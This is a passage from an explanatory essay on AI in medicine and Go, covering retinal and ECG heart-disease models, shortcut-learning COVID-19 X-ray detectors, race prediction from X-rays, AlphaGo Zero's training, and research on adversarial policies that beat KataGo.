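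During the same visit, staff collected the data for the standard calculator, including blood pressure and cholesterol. The calculator put 26% of participants at or above 7.5%. CLAiR flagged 91.1% of these people (its sensitivity) and cleared 86.2% of the others (its specificity). For 1,000 people like those in the trial, that gives:

| | Calculator: 7.5% or more | Calculator: below 7.5% |
|---|---|---|
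| CLAiR flags | 237 | 102 |
| CLAiR clears | 23 | 638 |

CLAiR flags 339 people, and 237 of them (70%) are also above the risk threshold according to the calculator. As with defects on an assembly line, this share falls when positive cases are rarer. If only 10% of an optician's customers were above the threshold, it would be about 42%.

The trial cannot show that CLAiR is better than the calculator, because it treated the calculator's results as the right answers. Kaul and Khurshid's objection to using doctors' opinions as the truth applies equally to a formula. If one of the 102 "false alarms" was a 50-year-old with damaged vessels who went on to have a heart attack four years later, the trial counted CLAiR's correct prediction as a mistake because it disagreed with the calculator's wrong one.

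High agreement may also be easier to achieve than it sounds. The calculator depends heavily on age and sex, and in Poplin and colleagues' study a model predicted both from photographs with little error. Many 40-year-olds are far below the calculator's threshold and many 75-year-olds are far above it, so a system that recognised only age and sex would agree with the calculator about a large share of participants. The College's announcement doesn't report that share, so it is difficult to say how much of the 91.1% and 86.2% comes from the condition of the vessels.

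Agreement is nevertheless a reasonable measure for McConnell's intended use. McConnell wants CLAiR to alert people who have not had the standard assessment, and says it would not replace that assessment. The photograph takes about five minutes and the analysis about 30 seconds, and 94% of the images in the trial were good enough to use. A fairly accurate copy of the calculator could be valuable to someone who visits an optician but rarely a doctor, provided they then see a doctor and get any treatment they need.

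Nobody has yet tested whether that happens often enough to prevent heart attacks. Korean regulators have authorised Reti-CVD, but Rho, Kang and colleagues found no randomised trial showing that patients do better when doctors use it (*Clinical Positioning and Implementation of a Deep-Learning Retinal Biomarker (Reti-CVD)*, 2026). They also point out that most of the evidence comes from one research group.

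Researchers could find out whether CLAiR predicts heart disease better than the calculator by following its participants for ten years and counting their heart attacks and strokes. But 874 people would probably be too few. At the 7% event rate that Thakur and colleagues found in UK Biobank, about 61 of them would have an event. Poplin and colleagues' test had 105 events and was still too small to detect a gain the size of Reti-CVD's.

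## Hidden patterns in electrocardiograms and chest X-rays

Poplin and colleagues' network had only about 500 cardiac events to learn from. Far more heart disease labels are available for electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Many patients who have an ECG later have an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that shows the heart's moving chambers and valves. A hospital can pair archived ECGs with the ultrasound findings and train a network to predict those findings from the ECGs.

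Researchers have trained networks on chest X-rays in much the same way, pairing each image with a diagnosis. A prominent ECG model kept most of its accuracy at other hospitals, but a group of COVID-19 detectors did not, because they had learned to recognise where an X-ray came from.

### Learning from a later ultrasound

Doctors mostly use an ECG to look for abnormal rhythms, blocked arteries and past heart attacks. They use ultrasound to look for structural heart disease, which includes faulty valves and weak or thickened heart muscle. The cardiologist Pierre Elias recalls being taught at medical school that an ECG cannot show heart failure or valve disease (Physics World, *Deep-learning model outperforms cardiologists in identifying hidden heart disease*, 2025).

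*Artificial intelligence in valvular heart disease* explains that a narrowed aortic valve makes the heart pump against high pressure for years, which changes the size of its chambers and the way electrical signals travel through it. Doctors know some of the resulting signs on the ECG, but these are absent in many patients and also appear in people whose valves are fine.

Elias's team at NewYork-Presbyterian hospital and Columbia University built a network called EchoNext and described it in *Nature* in July 2025. They trained it on ECGs and ultrasounds from about 230,000 patients. Its inputs are the ECG trace, the patient's age and sex, and five standard measurements, such as heart rate. Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller public version, EchoNext-Mini, in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* and set out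 the rules for its labels. A patient counts as having structural heart disease if an ultrasound within a year after the ECG found at least one of eleven problems. One is a heart wall at least 1.3 cm thick. Another is an ejection fraction of 45% or less, meaning the left ventricle pumps out no more than 45% of its blood with each beat.

Because the labels come from the ultrasound and not from a cardiologist's reading of the electrocardiogram, the network can learn signs that no cardiologist knows.

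### Thirteen cardiologists

To compare EchoNext with cardiologists, the researchers had 13 of them make 3,200 ECG reviews, half with EchoNext's help. According to NewYork-Presbyterian, the cardiologists scored 64% on their own and 69% with help, while EchoNext alone scored 77%. The hospital describes these figures as the share of structural heart problems found, but JUCM's *AI Model Expands ECG’s Diagnostic Potential*, citing the published results, describes them as accuracy, the share of all ECGs judged correctly. Accuracy would be the stronger result because false alarms also lower it.

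The cardiologists did not have the patient's history or a physical examination, as JUCM points out. They had also been taught that the task was impossible, like the radiologists who tried to predict the course of arthritis from a scan. The comparison is good evidence that EchoNext uses information that experts mostly can't see, but it only weakly supports the claim that EchoNext diagnoses heart disease better than a cardiologist who sees the patient in person.

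With EchoNext's help, the cardiologists still did eight points worse than EchoNext alone. Like the Siemens workers without heatmaps, they would have done better if they had always accepted the model's prediction. But a heatmap might help cardiologists less than it helped at Siemens, because they have less to check if no person can see the pattern.

The team then ran EchoNext for eight months on nearly 85,000 patients who had never had an echocardiogram, without showing the results to their doctors. It rated 9% of the patients, more than 7,500 people, as high-risk. Over the next year, 55% of the high-risk patients had a first echocardiogram anyway, and nearly three quarters of those scans showed structural heart disease, twice the usual rate for a first scan.

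NewYork-Presbyterian estimates that scanning the remaining high-risk patients might have found about 2,000 more cases. The estimate assumes that disease was as common among the patients doctors didn't scan as among those they did. Doctors presumably scanned the patients who seemed sickest, so the real number is probably lower.

### The same model in Boston

Otabor and colleagues ran EchoNext-Mini, without retraining it, on 45,878 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its AUC was 0.790, compared with 0.820 on its own test set from New York. The full EchoNext had shown a larger drop, from 0.852 to between 0.78 and 0.80. The two populations differed considerably, with white patients making up 69% of the Boston group and 29% of the New York data. EchoNext-Mini also ranked patients of similar age fairly well, with AUCs of 0.73 to 0.77 in three age bands, so its predictions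 were not based only on age, which was one of its inputs.

The ranking carried over to Boston, but the probabilities for individual conditions were wrong in both cities. EchoNext-Mini gave the Boston patients an average probability of 39% for a moderate or large build-up of fluid around the heart, but only 0.6% of them had one. The model made the same kind of mistake on its own test set, so distribution shift was not the cause. Its scores looked as if every condition were about equally common.

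Otabor and colleagues corrected this with the log-odds of a probability p:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

They added the log-odds of π, the share of patients in the training data who had the condition:

logit(corrected p) = logit(p) + logit(π)

Suppose 5% of the training patients had a condition and the model gives a new patient a score of 40%. The log-odds are −2.94 for the 5% and −0.41 for the 40%. They add up to −3.35, which corresponds to a probability of 3.4%. This adjustment moves every patient's log-odds by the same amount, so it doesn't change the order of the patients or the AUC, which is why the AUC could be good despite the problem.

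The ranking could still help a hospital that has more patients waiting than it can scan. If the Boston hospital had scanned only the 10% of patients with the highest scores, it would have found 19% of the structural heart disease, compared with 10% if it had scanned patients in random order. The gain would be smaller in practice because hospitals don't scan patients in random order. All these patients were scanned because a doctor ordered it, and almost half had structural heart disease, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model would screen the general public.

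Missing labels are another weakness. If nobody had recorded whether a valve leaked, the researchers assumed it didn't, following EchoNext's rule. In Boston, the AUC for a leaking aortic valve was 0.730 under this rule and 0.634 when they counted only scans in which someone had graded the leak. They think the true figure lies between the two, because doctors tend to grade a valve when they already suspect a leak.

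### Do patients benefit?

Two large randomised trials of other ECG models tested whether an alert leads doctors to find more patients with a low ejection fraction, defined here as 50% or less. The first was EAGLE, an American trial published in 2021. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the second, at a hospital in Taiwan. In both, the network scored every patient's ECG, but only doctors in the alert group saw the result. The EAGLE figures come from Tsai and colleagues and from *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*. The ultrasound percentages for Taiwan are calculated from patient numbers.

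| | EAGLE | Tsai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 22,641, mostly outpatients | 13,631 inpatients |
| New diagnoses, with alerts | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| New diagnoses, without alerts | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| High-risk patients given an ultrasound, with alerts | 49.6% | 36.7% |
| High-risk patients given an ultrasound, without alerts | 38.1% | 42.5% |

In EAGLE, the alerts seem to have worked by sending more high-risk patients for an ultrasound. In Taiwan, the alerts didn't lead to more ultrasounds for these patients, but 34% of the ultrasounds they had in the alert group showed a low ejection fraction, compared with 20% in the other group. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the alerts prompted doctors to consult cardiologists, who were better at choosing whom to scan. Consultations for high-risk patients did rise, from 23.5% to 29.3%, but the researchers decided to examine this only after seeing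 the data.

*Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) pooled these trials with a smaller one among pregnant and recently pregnant women in Nigeria. Alerts raised new diagnoses by 36%, or about one extra diagnosis for every 204 people screened. The paper rates the certainty of this result as high in its text but low in its table. The lower rating is easier to defend, because doctors knew which patients had alerts and every woman in the Nigerian AI group had an ultrasound whatever her ECG showed.

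More diagnoses do not necessarily make patients healthier. Tsai and colleagues found no difference in deaths within 30 days, though that is a short time for heart failure treatment to have an effect. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* notes that neither EAGLE nor the Taiwanese trial was designed to measure benefits to patients.

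Another Taiwanese trial found that AI alerts reduced deaths. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), a network used electrocardiograms to predict patients' risk of death and warned doctors about those most at risk. The trial covered 15,965 hospital patients and 39 doctors. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% in the group without alerts, or about one death fewer for every 140 patients. The difference came mainly from the high-risk patients, whose risk of death was 31% lower with alerts. Topol points out in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that none of the 88 randomised trials of medical AI published before this one had aimed mainly to reduce deaths.

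This is the best evidence that a hidden pattern in an ECG can help patients, but it comes from one trial at two hospitals. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* reports that several of the researchers declared a financial interest in the system. The result may not apply to models that detect a particular disease. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools for the Screening of Structural and Valvular Heart* finds that those models led to earlier detection but found no reduction in deaths or hospital admissions, and it advises against widespread use for now.

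American regulators have nevertheless cleared EchoNext to detect six types of structural heart disease, and doctors can use it free through the platform OpenEvidence. A trial in eight emergency departments was due to end in 2026. NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance to Aid Early Detection* describes a 45-year-old man in the trial whom doctors had treated for asthma and sent home. EchoNext rated him high-risk, an ultrasound showed advanced heart muscle disease, and he had a heart transplant six months after the diagnosis. The alert may well have saved his life, but a single case can't show how often that happens or how many healthy people have an unnecessary scan. Elias is a founder of the company developing EchoNext commercially, and the hospital has invested in it.

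### COVID-19 detectors that recognised the source

Early in the pandemic, dozens of studies presented networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays, often with high scores. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee investigated such models (University of Washington's Allen School, 2021). X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, and the researchers suspected that the networks had learned from data in which all the positive images came from one collection and all the negative images from another. They call this worst-case confounding.

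A network trained on such data can reach zero error without learning anything about the disease. In the training images, the patient has COVID-19 exactly when the image comes from the first collection. Minimising the error therefore doesn't favour recognising the disease over recognising the collection, which may be easier. Testing on images held out from the same data doesn't expose the mistake, because the disease and the collection coincide there too.

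They stop agreeing at a new hospital. Suppose 100 patients there have COVID-19 and 100 don't, and all the hospital's X-rays look like those in the first collection. A network that has only learned to recognise which collection an X-ray came from will flag all 200 patients as having COVID-19. It finds every case but is right about only half the patients, no better than chance.

DeGrave and colleagues designed a model typical of the published ones and trained hundreds of slightly different versions of it, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The models did well on new images from the collections they had learned from, but the Allen School reports that their accuracy fell by half on images meant to represent other hospitals. It's not clear whether the whole score halved or only the margin over guessing, but either would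 be a severe loss for a diagnostic test. A score of 98% would fall to 49% in the first case, about the same as guessing, and to 74% in the second.

The researchers used heatmaps and generative adversarial networks to find out what the models had learned. The heatmaps highlighted the lungs in some cases, but also the corners of the image and the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. Generative adversarial networks can redraw an image to look more like those in another group. If the redrawn "positive" version has different lettering, the model probably uses the lettering to decide. Delavari and colleagues later altered retinal photographs for a similar purpose, but the altered images led them to features of the eye.

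The models' shortcuts included these text markers and the patient's position. The researchers also trained models on a more uniform collection of images from a single region, which they expected to contain fewer shortcuts, but those models lost just as much accuracy elsewhere.

DeGrave thought it unlikely that many hospitals had used these models on patients, because doctors normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one, COVID-Net, did reach several hospitals, though perhaps only for research.

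### Reading race from an X-ray

The COVID-19 detectors failed because their pattern was not a sign of disease and did not hold at other hospitals. Using a pattern can also be harmful when it holds almost everywhere. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. (The 2022 journal version lists Judy Gichoya as first author.) Radiologists know of no reliable sign of race in an X-ray, and the researchers conclude that experts cannot do this task.

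The researchers suspected that the networks might be predicting race from body weight, diseases that are more common in one group, or differences in bone density. So they tried to predict race from some of these factors alone, and also removed the brightest parts of the X-rays to hide differences in bone density.

| What the model received | AUC for identifying Black patients |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray from the same source as the training data | 0.95–0.99 |
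| Chest X-ray from another source | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest X-ray without the brightest detail | 0.94–0.96 |
| List of diagnoses only | 0.57–0.61 |
| Body mass index only | 0.55 |

No single part of the image explained the result. When Banerjee and colleagues divided the X-rays into nine squares and blanked out any one of them, the AUC for identifying white patients stayed at 0.90 or 0.91. Some single squares, enlarged and used alone, gave an AUC almost as high. Networks also did well on images so heavily filtered that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. The researchers did not find out what information the networks were using.

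Such a signal could do harm. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 Black and 1,000 white patients, and 100 in each group have the same lung disease. Doctors have diagnosed it in 90 of the white patients but only 60 of the Black patients, who had fewer follow-up scans. Training on these diagnoses will push a network that can recognise race to give Black patients lower scores for the disease, even when their lungs look the same as white patients' lungs. The network will still do well on the hospital's own test data, because that data has the same gap in diagnoses. A radiologist who checks the network's work cannot see race in the image, and so cannot tell why one patient's score is lower than another's.

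Banerjee and colleagues replaced the last layer of a network trained to detect disease, then trained only the new layer to predict race. It identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86, which shows that the network's internal description of an X-ray contains information about race. The researchers think the original last layer probably used that information to diagnose disease, but their experiment doesn't show this.

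Since the signal is spread across the whole image, removing it would probably ruin the X-ray for diagnosis. Banerjee and colleagues instead recommend checking a model's results for racial bias and training models to perform equally well for each group. Otabor and colleagues did such a check on EchoNext-Mini and found similar AUCs, between 0.78 and 0.81, in all racial and ethnic groups. That is mildly reassuring, but the labels wouldn't show whether doctors had overlooked more disease in one group.

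### What each test can rule out

Testing at a new hospital revealed that the COVID-19 detectors relied on shortcuts, but this method catches only shortcuts that differ between hospitals. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, which is visible on an X-ray. A network that learns to spot drains will find patients whom doctors have already diagnosed and treated, at any hospital that uses drains. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) exposed this shortcut by leaving out the images with drains, which lowered the models' performance on two large collections of X-rays.

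Researchers can remove a cue, such as a chest drain, only if they suspect that the model uses it. The shortcut studies also date from 2021 and 2022, so they don't show how often newer models have the same fault. EchoNext-Mini performed only slightly worse in Boston, so it probably doesn't depend mainly on the practices of one New York hospital, but it could still be using something that both hospitals share.

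Testing experts on the same input as the model shows whether the pattern is hidden from them, but a cardiologist's low score on the same ECGs does not show that EchoNext's pattern comes from the heart. If the pattern is hidden, experts can't easily catch the model's mistakes, so the other tests matter more.

A randomised trial can directly measure whether a network's warnings help patients, even if nobody knows what the network has detected. The network in the Taiwanese mortality trial may have detected failing hearts, the effects of a drug or general frailty. The warning could help in each case, because it made a doctor look again at a patient who was likely to die. But to treat what the network had detected, a doctor would need to know which of these it was. If the ECG showed the effects of a drug, for instance, the drug might be causing the deaths, or doctors might be giving it to the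 patients who were already sickest.

A network with a high AUC has picked up statistical patterns in its data, as the COVID-19 detectors also did. To find the cause, researchers need further experiments, such as changing the suspected feature and seeing what happens to the patient. They also need a trial in which some doctors receive the prediction and others don't, to test whether it is useful.

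## Go: far beyond human play, and still beatable

Landgrebe and Smith use Go as an example of a task that a machine does both better and more cheaply than people. Finishing a game and counting the points shows whether a program's moves were good enough, whereas it took a trial of nearly 16,000 patients to find out whether an ECG network's warnings reduced deaths.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The game has roughly 10^172 possible positions, far too many for any computer to examine.

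In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best professionals, by four games to one. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, recalls that almost all commentators said no human would have played its 37th move in the second game. DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Lee thought for more than 12 minutes before replying, and lost the game. In the fourth game, Lee played a surprising move, the 78th. AlphaGo then made a series of elementary mistakes and resigned, according to Yangcheng Evening News's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026).

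### How the programs choose a move

AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a search. A policy network gave the probability of each possible move, and a value network estimated who was winning. DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it by reinforcement learning. The value network learned to predict the winner of games that the policy network played against itself. During a match, the program looked ahead mainly along moves to which the policy network gave high probabilities. It used the value network and quick simulated games to evaluate the positions it reached.

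The next version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how they merged the two networks into one and trained it entirely by self-play, in which a system improves by playing against versions of itself. For a position s, the network gives

(p, v) = f(s)

where p is a list of probabilities for the possible moves and v is the expected result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

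The program then runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. For each move it stores the network's probability P, the number of times N that the search has tried the move, and the average value Q of the positions it led to. At every fork the search follows the move with the highest

Q + kP / (1 + N)

where k is the same for all the moves at that fork. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the network considers likely but the search has rarely tried. An invented position with three moves and k = 2 shows how this works:

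| Move | P | N | Q | Q + kP / (1 + N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The search follows B until it reaches a position not yet in the tree, which the network evaluates. Suppose the value is −0.30 for the player choosing between A, B and C. B now has three visits, and its average falls to (0.06 + 0.06 − 0.30) / 3, or −0.06. Its total drops to 0.09, so the next simulation follows A. If the value had been +0.30, B's total would have risen to 0.29 and the search would have followed B again.

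In its first training run, AlphaGo Zero did this 1,600 times before each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. It then picked a move according to how often the search had visited each one.

### Learning from its own searches

The visit counts also serve as training targets. Suppose the 1,600 simulations end with 1,200 visits to A, 80 to B and 320 to C. Divided by the total, these give the search probabilities π, which are 75%, 5% and 20%. The network's first guess was 60%, 30% and 10%. When the game ends, the program also records the result z, which is +1 if the player to move in that position went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training reduces the loss

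(z − v)² − Σ π ln p

plus a small penalty on large parameters, which discourages memorising. If the player won and v was 0.1, the first term is 0.81. The second is 0.90, and it would fall to 0.69 if the network's probabilities matched the search's exactly. Gradient descent therefore raises v and moves p towards 75%, 5% and 20%.

The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. By learning from the search, the network comes to suggest immediately moves that previously took 1,600 simulations to find. The next search then starts from better suggestions and produces better moves for the network to learn from. Training also corrects the network's estimates of who will win, using the results of finished games.

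Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict experts' moves. It predicted human moves more accurately than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught program beat it within its first 24 hours of training. Sutton described this limit on learning from experts.

AlphaGo Zero sometimes learned things in an odd order. It rediscovered standard human corner sequences and later preferred variations that professionals had not known. But it was slow to learn ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board and are among the first things human beginners learn.

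### How far ahead of people

Silver and colleagues rated the programs on the Elo scale, using a tournament with five seconds per move. A player rated d points above an opponent should win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their games, or about three in four with a 200-point lead. TPUs are Google's chips for neural networks.

| Program | Elo | Hardware | Notable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | 176 graphics processors | Beat the European champion Fan Hui, 2015 |
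| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 48 TPUs | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, 2016 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 4 TPUs | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, 2017 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | 4 TPUs | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

A smaller AlphaGo Zero, trained for only three days, had already beaten AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the time limits of the match in Seoul. The formula predicts that the full version should win 87% of its games against AlphaGo Master, and it won 89 of 100. Without searching ahead, the full version's network scored 3,055, slightly below AlphaGo Fan, so search added more than 2,000 points.

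AlphaZero applied almost the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that it won 61% of its Go games against the three-day AlphaGo Zero. In 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, while examining a thousandth as many positions per second. The training method is general, but the researchers trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

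A match in July 2026 gives a rough idea of the gap between people and programs in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo, a free program trained in much the same way as AlphaZero, by two games to one. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, omits the conditions. Shin received a two-stone handicap in every game, which gave him an initial lead of 18.5 points in the deciding game, according to Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. KataGo ran on four gaming graphics cards.

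Even so, most people in the Go world had expected Shin to lose. Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, but nobody seems to have thought an even match was worth holding. The last professionals to play an even match, Lee and Ke Jie, lost 4–1 and 3–0.

### Cheap games, expensive training

These programs are more effective than people at ordinary Go. Whether they are more efficient depends on how many games they play after training. AlphaZero's Go training used 5,000 TPUs for 13 days to generate games, a total of 1.56 million TPU-hours. At a hypothetical price of $1 per TPU-hour, that would cost $1.56 million, excluding engineers' pay. A game with three hours of thinking time on four TPUs would cost another $12. If a professional charged $100 an hour, the same game would cost $300, and AlphaZero would become cheaper after about 5,400 games.

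Few people would pay for 5,400 games by AlphaZero, since most spectators want to watch people. Analysis is a more realistic product because players use it every day, and its cost has fallen a lot. KataGo beat two earlier programs of the AlphaZero type after the equivalent of 513 days of computing on a single graphics processor, which would cost about $12,300 at $1 an hour. Anyone can download KataGo, so its users share that cost, much as firms would share the cost of a common vision system. Landgrebe and Smith's claim that Go programs are more efficient is right for analysis, but only because so many people use the same trained network.

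The number of games needed is much less impressive. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days, and a larger version played 29 million in 40 days. A professional who played three games a day for 45 years would play about 49,000, so the shorter run equals about 100 such careers and the longer run nearly 600. AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, when it had played roughly 50 careers' worth of games, assuming a steady rate.

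The comparison is somewhat unfair to the program, which started with only the rules, while a professional learns from teachers, books and strategies that people developed over thousands of years. Still, a talented child who studies all of this needs far fewer than 4.9 million games to become a strong player. The same gap in sample efficiency appears in video games.

### Why Go suits the method

Dean describes AlphaGo as a combination of fairly standard parts, most of them familiar to students in a reinforcement learning class. It succeeded partly because Go has fixed rules, involves no chance, and lets both players see the whole board. A program can therefore work out exactly what position a move leads to without making the move in a real game. In mammography, a computer cannot simulate what would have happened if a radiologist had recalled a particular woman.

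The score in Go is also unambiguous, so a program can apply the rules to score millions of games with almost no computation. A program that scores attempts without human judgment is called an automatic checker. Proof checkers do the same job in mathematics, where researchers have built systems that use similar search methods.

AlphaGo Zero used a convolutional network, which looks for the same local patterns everywhere in an image. This design suits Go because the rules are the same all over the board and capturing depends on neighbouring points. Rotating or reflecting the board also doesn't change what a Go position means, so AlphaGo Zero could turn each position into eight training examples. AlphaZero didn't use this symmetry, because it also played chess, whose rules are not symmetrical. It still played Go better than the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

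### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

A program that plays only against itself never meets an opponent with very different habits. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such an opponent, called an adversary, to beat KataGo. They wanted to find weaknesses rather than build a better Go player. The adversary played repeatedly against a copy of KataGo whose parameters never changed. It used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, and it learned only from its own side of each game.

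Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used in KataGo's training. This worked almost every time against KataGo without search, but a simple rule restricting when KataGo could pass stopped it completely. The researchers then trained a second adversary with about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. In the table, a visit is one simulation of the tree search.

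| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best professionals. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, so searching longer is not a practical defence.

The adversary wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring, and losing so many stones loses the game. For most of the game, KataGo predicts with more than 99% confidence that it will win, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The faulty bottle classifier was similarly confident about many of its mistakes.

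The adversary is otherwise a terrible player. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a Go novice, beat it by 65.5 points in one game and 36.5 in another, according to the project's game records, *Human games*. So a novice beats the adversary, which beats KataGo, which beats every professional in ordinary play. Elo ratings cannot describe this circle, because they give each player a single number and assume that the player with the higher number usually wins. They predict results well when opponents play in broadly similar ways, as AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master did.

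People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, one of Wang's co-authors, is one level below the top amateur ranking, according to the Financial Times. Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against KataGo (PC Gamer, *A human has beat an AI*). Wang and colleagues report that Pelrine needed no computer help during play and won even after giving a KataGo program a nine-stone handicap. A professional with nine extra stones would almost never lose to anyone. Three years later, Shin needed a two-stone handicap in his own favor when he played ordinary Go against KataGo.

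### Defences that hold until the next attack

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions where the attack was under way. The original adversary then almost stopped winning, but after more training it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against a May 2023 version of KataGo with 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on newer networks and tried two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. They then trained new adversaries against each defence.

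| Defended program | Visits per move | Won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on attack positions | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more attack positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the amount of search differs and two different adversaries attacked the nine-round version. The 91% also came from a new attack that didn't use a ring, unlike all the others in the table. KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier position stopped it from capturing one back.

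The defences did help. The adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round version won only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Finding new attacks also took more computing than retraining against known ones, by a factor of 18 over the nine rounds. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. The newest system they attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't show how well the version that played Shin would withstand such attacks.

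KataGo's developer had suggested that the weakness exists because a convolutional network learns a local method for judging whether a group will survive, and this method fails on large groups. But the vision transformer had the same weakness, and it lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, because two identical players may settle into habits that their games never test. This explanation is plausible but not established, since a deeper transformer might still do better.

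If that is right, Landgrebe and Smith were too quick to exempt games from their complaint about narrow training data. A program that plays itself generates only the positions that arise in those games, and millions of games may include hardly any in which an opponent patiently surrounds a ring of stones.

### What professionals learned

Shin, Kim and van Opheusden (2023) studied 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They scored each move by comparing it with the one a Go program would have chosen. After programs overtook people, professionals' moves improved and more of them were new, meaning nobody had played them before in the same situation. The new moves contributed more to the improvement than familiar ones did.

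Scientific American reports that players memorising the programs' moves could not account for all of the improvement and was unlikely to explain the increase in new moves. Shin and colleagues say only that AI "may have" improved human decisions. They compared periods and could not run an experiment, and professionals may also have improved for other reasons.

The scores also come from a program, so a player who learns to choose the program's moves will score higher almost by definition. This is Kaul and Khurshid's answer-key problem, but it is less serious in Go because the programs beat professionals. The scores are probably reliable for ordinary positions but not for rings.

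The same caution applies to *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), which uses KataGo to measure how tense a position is. It changes the position slightly and calculates how much this shifts KataGo's forecast of who will own each point. The pattern was similar whether KataGo searched 20 positions or 200, which shows that the measure is stable. But more search by the same program might not correct a mistake that it makes at every depth.

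Players seem convinced that they can learn from AI. Shin Jin-seo studies with AI for more than ten hours a day, according to Yangcheng Evening News, and matches its recommended moves 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5%. Marc Lanctot, who worked on AlphaZero, says in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that it was a delight to see human play improve. Pelrine also won by learning from a machine, though one that a novice could beat.

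### Do people have the same problem?

A defender of the programs can reply that people have blind spots too. For centuries, professionals played corner sequences that programs have since replaced, and factory inspectors miss defects that rarely appear. The programs also faced a test that no human has to face, because nobody can train an opponent against millions of copies of Lee Sedol, each with no memory of the previous game. If researchers could, they might well find a ridiculous strategy that beat him every time.

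For this reason, we shouldn't conclude that people have no such weaknesses. But people and programs respond differently once a weakness is found. Tseng and colleagues say that a person can easily explain to a novice how to defend against the ring attack. Human players find the variations that their adversaries discovered about equally easy to handle. KataGo trained on many examples of the attack but still lost when the ring was longer or the group inside it was smaller. It had learned to handle particular rings without fully learning the general rule that an opponent can capture a ring like any other group.

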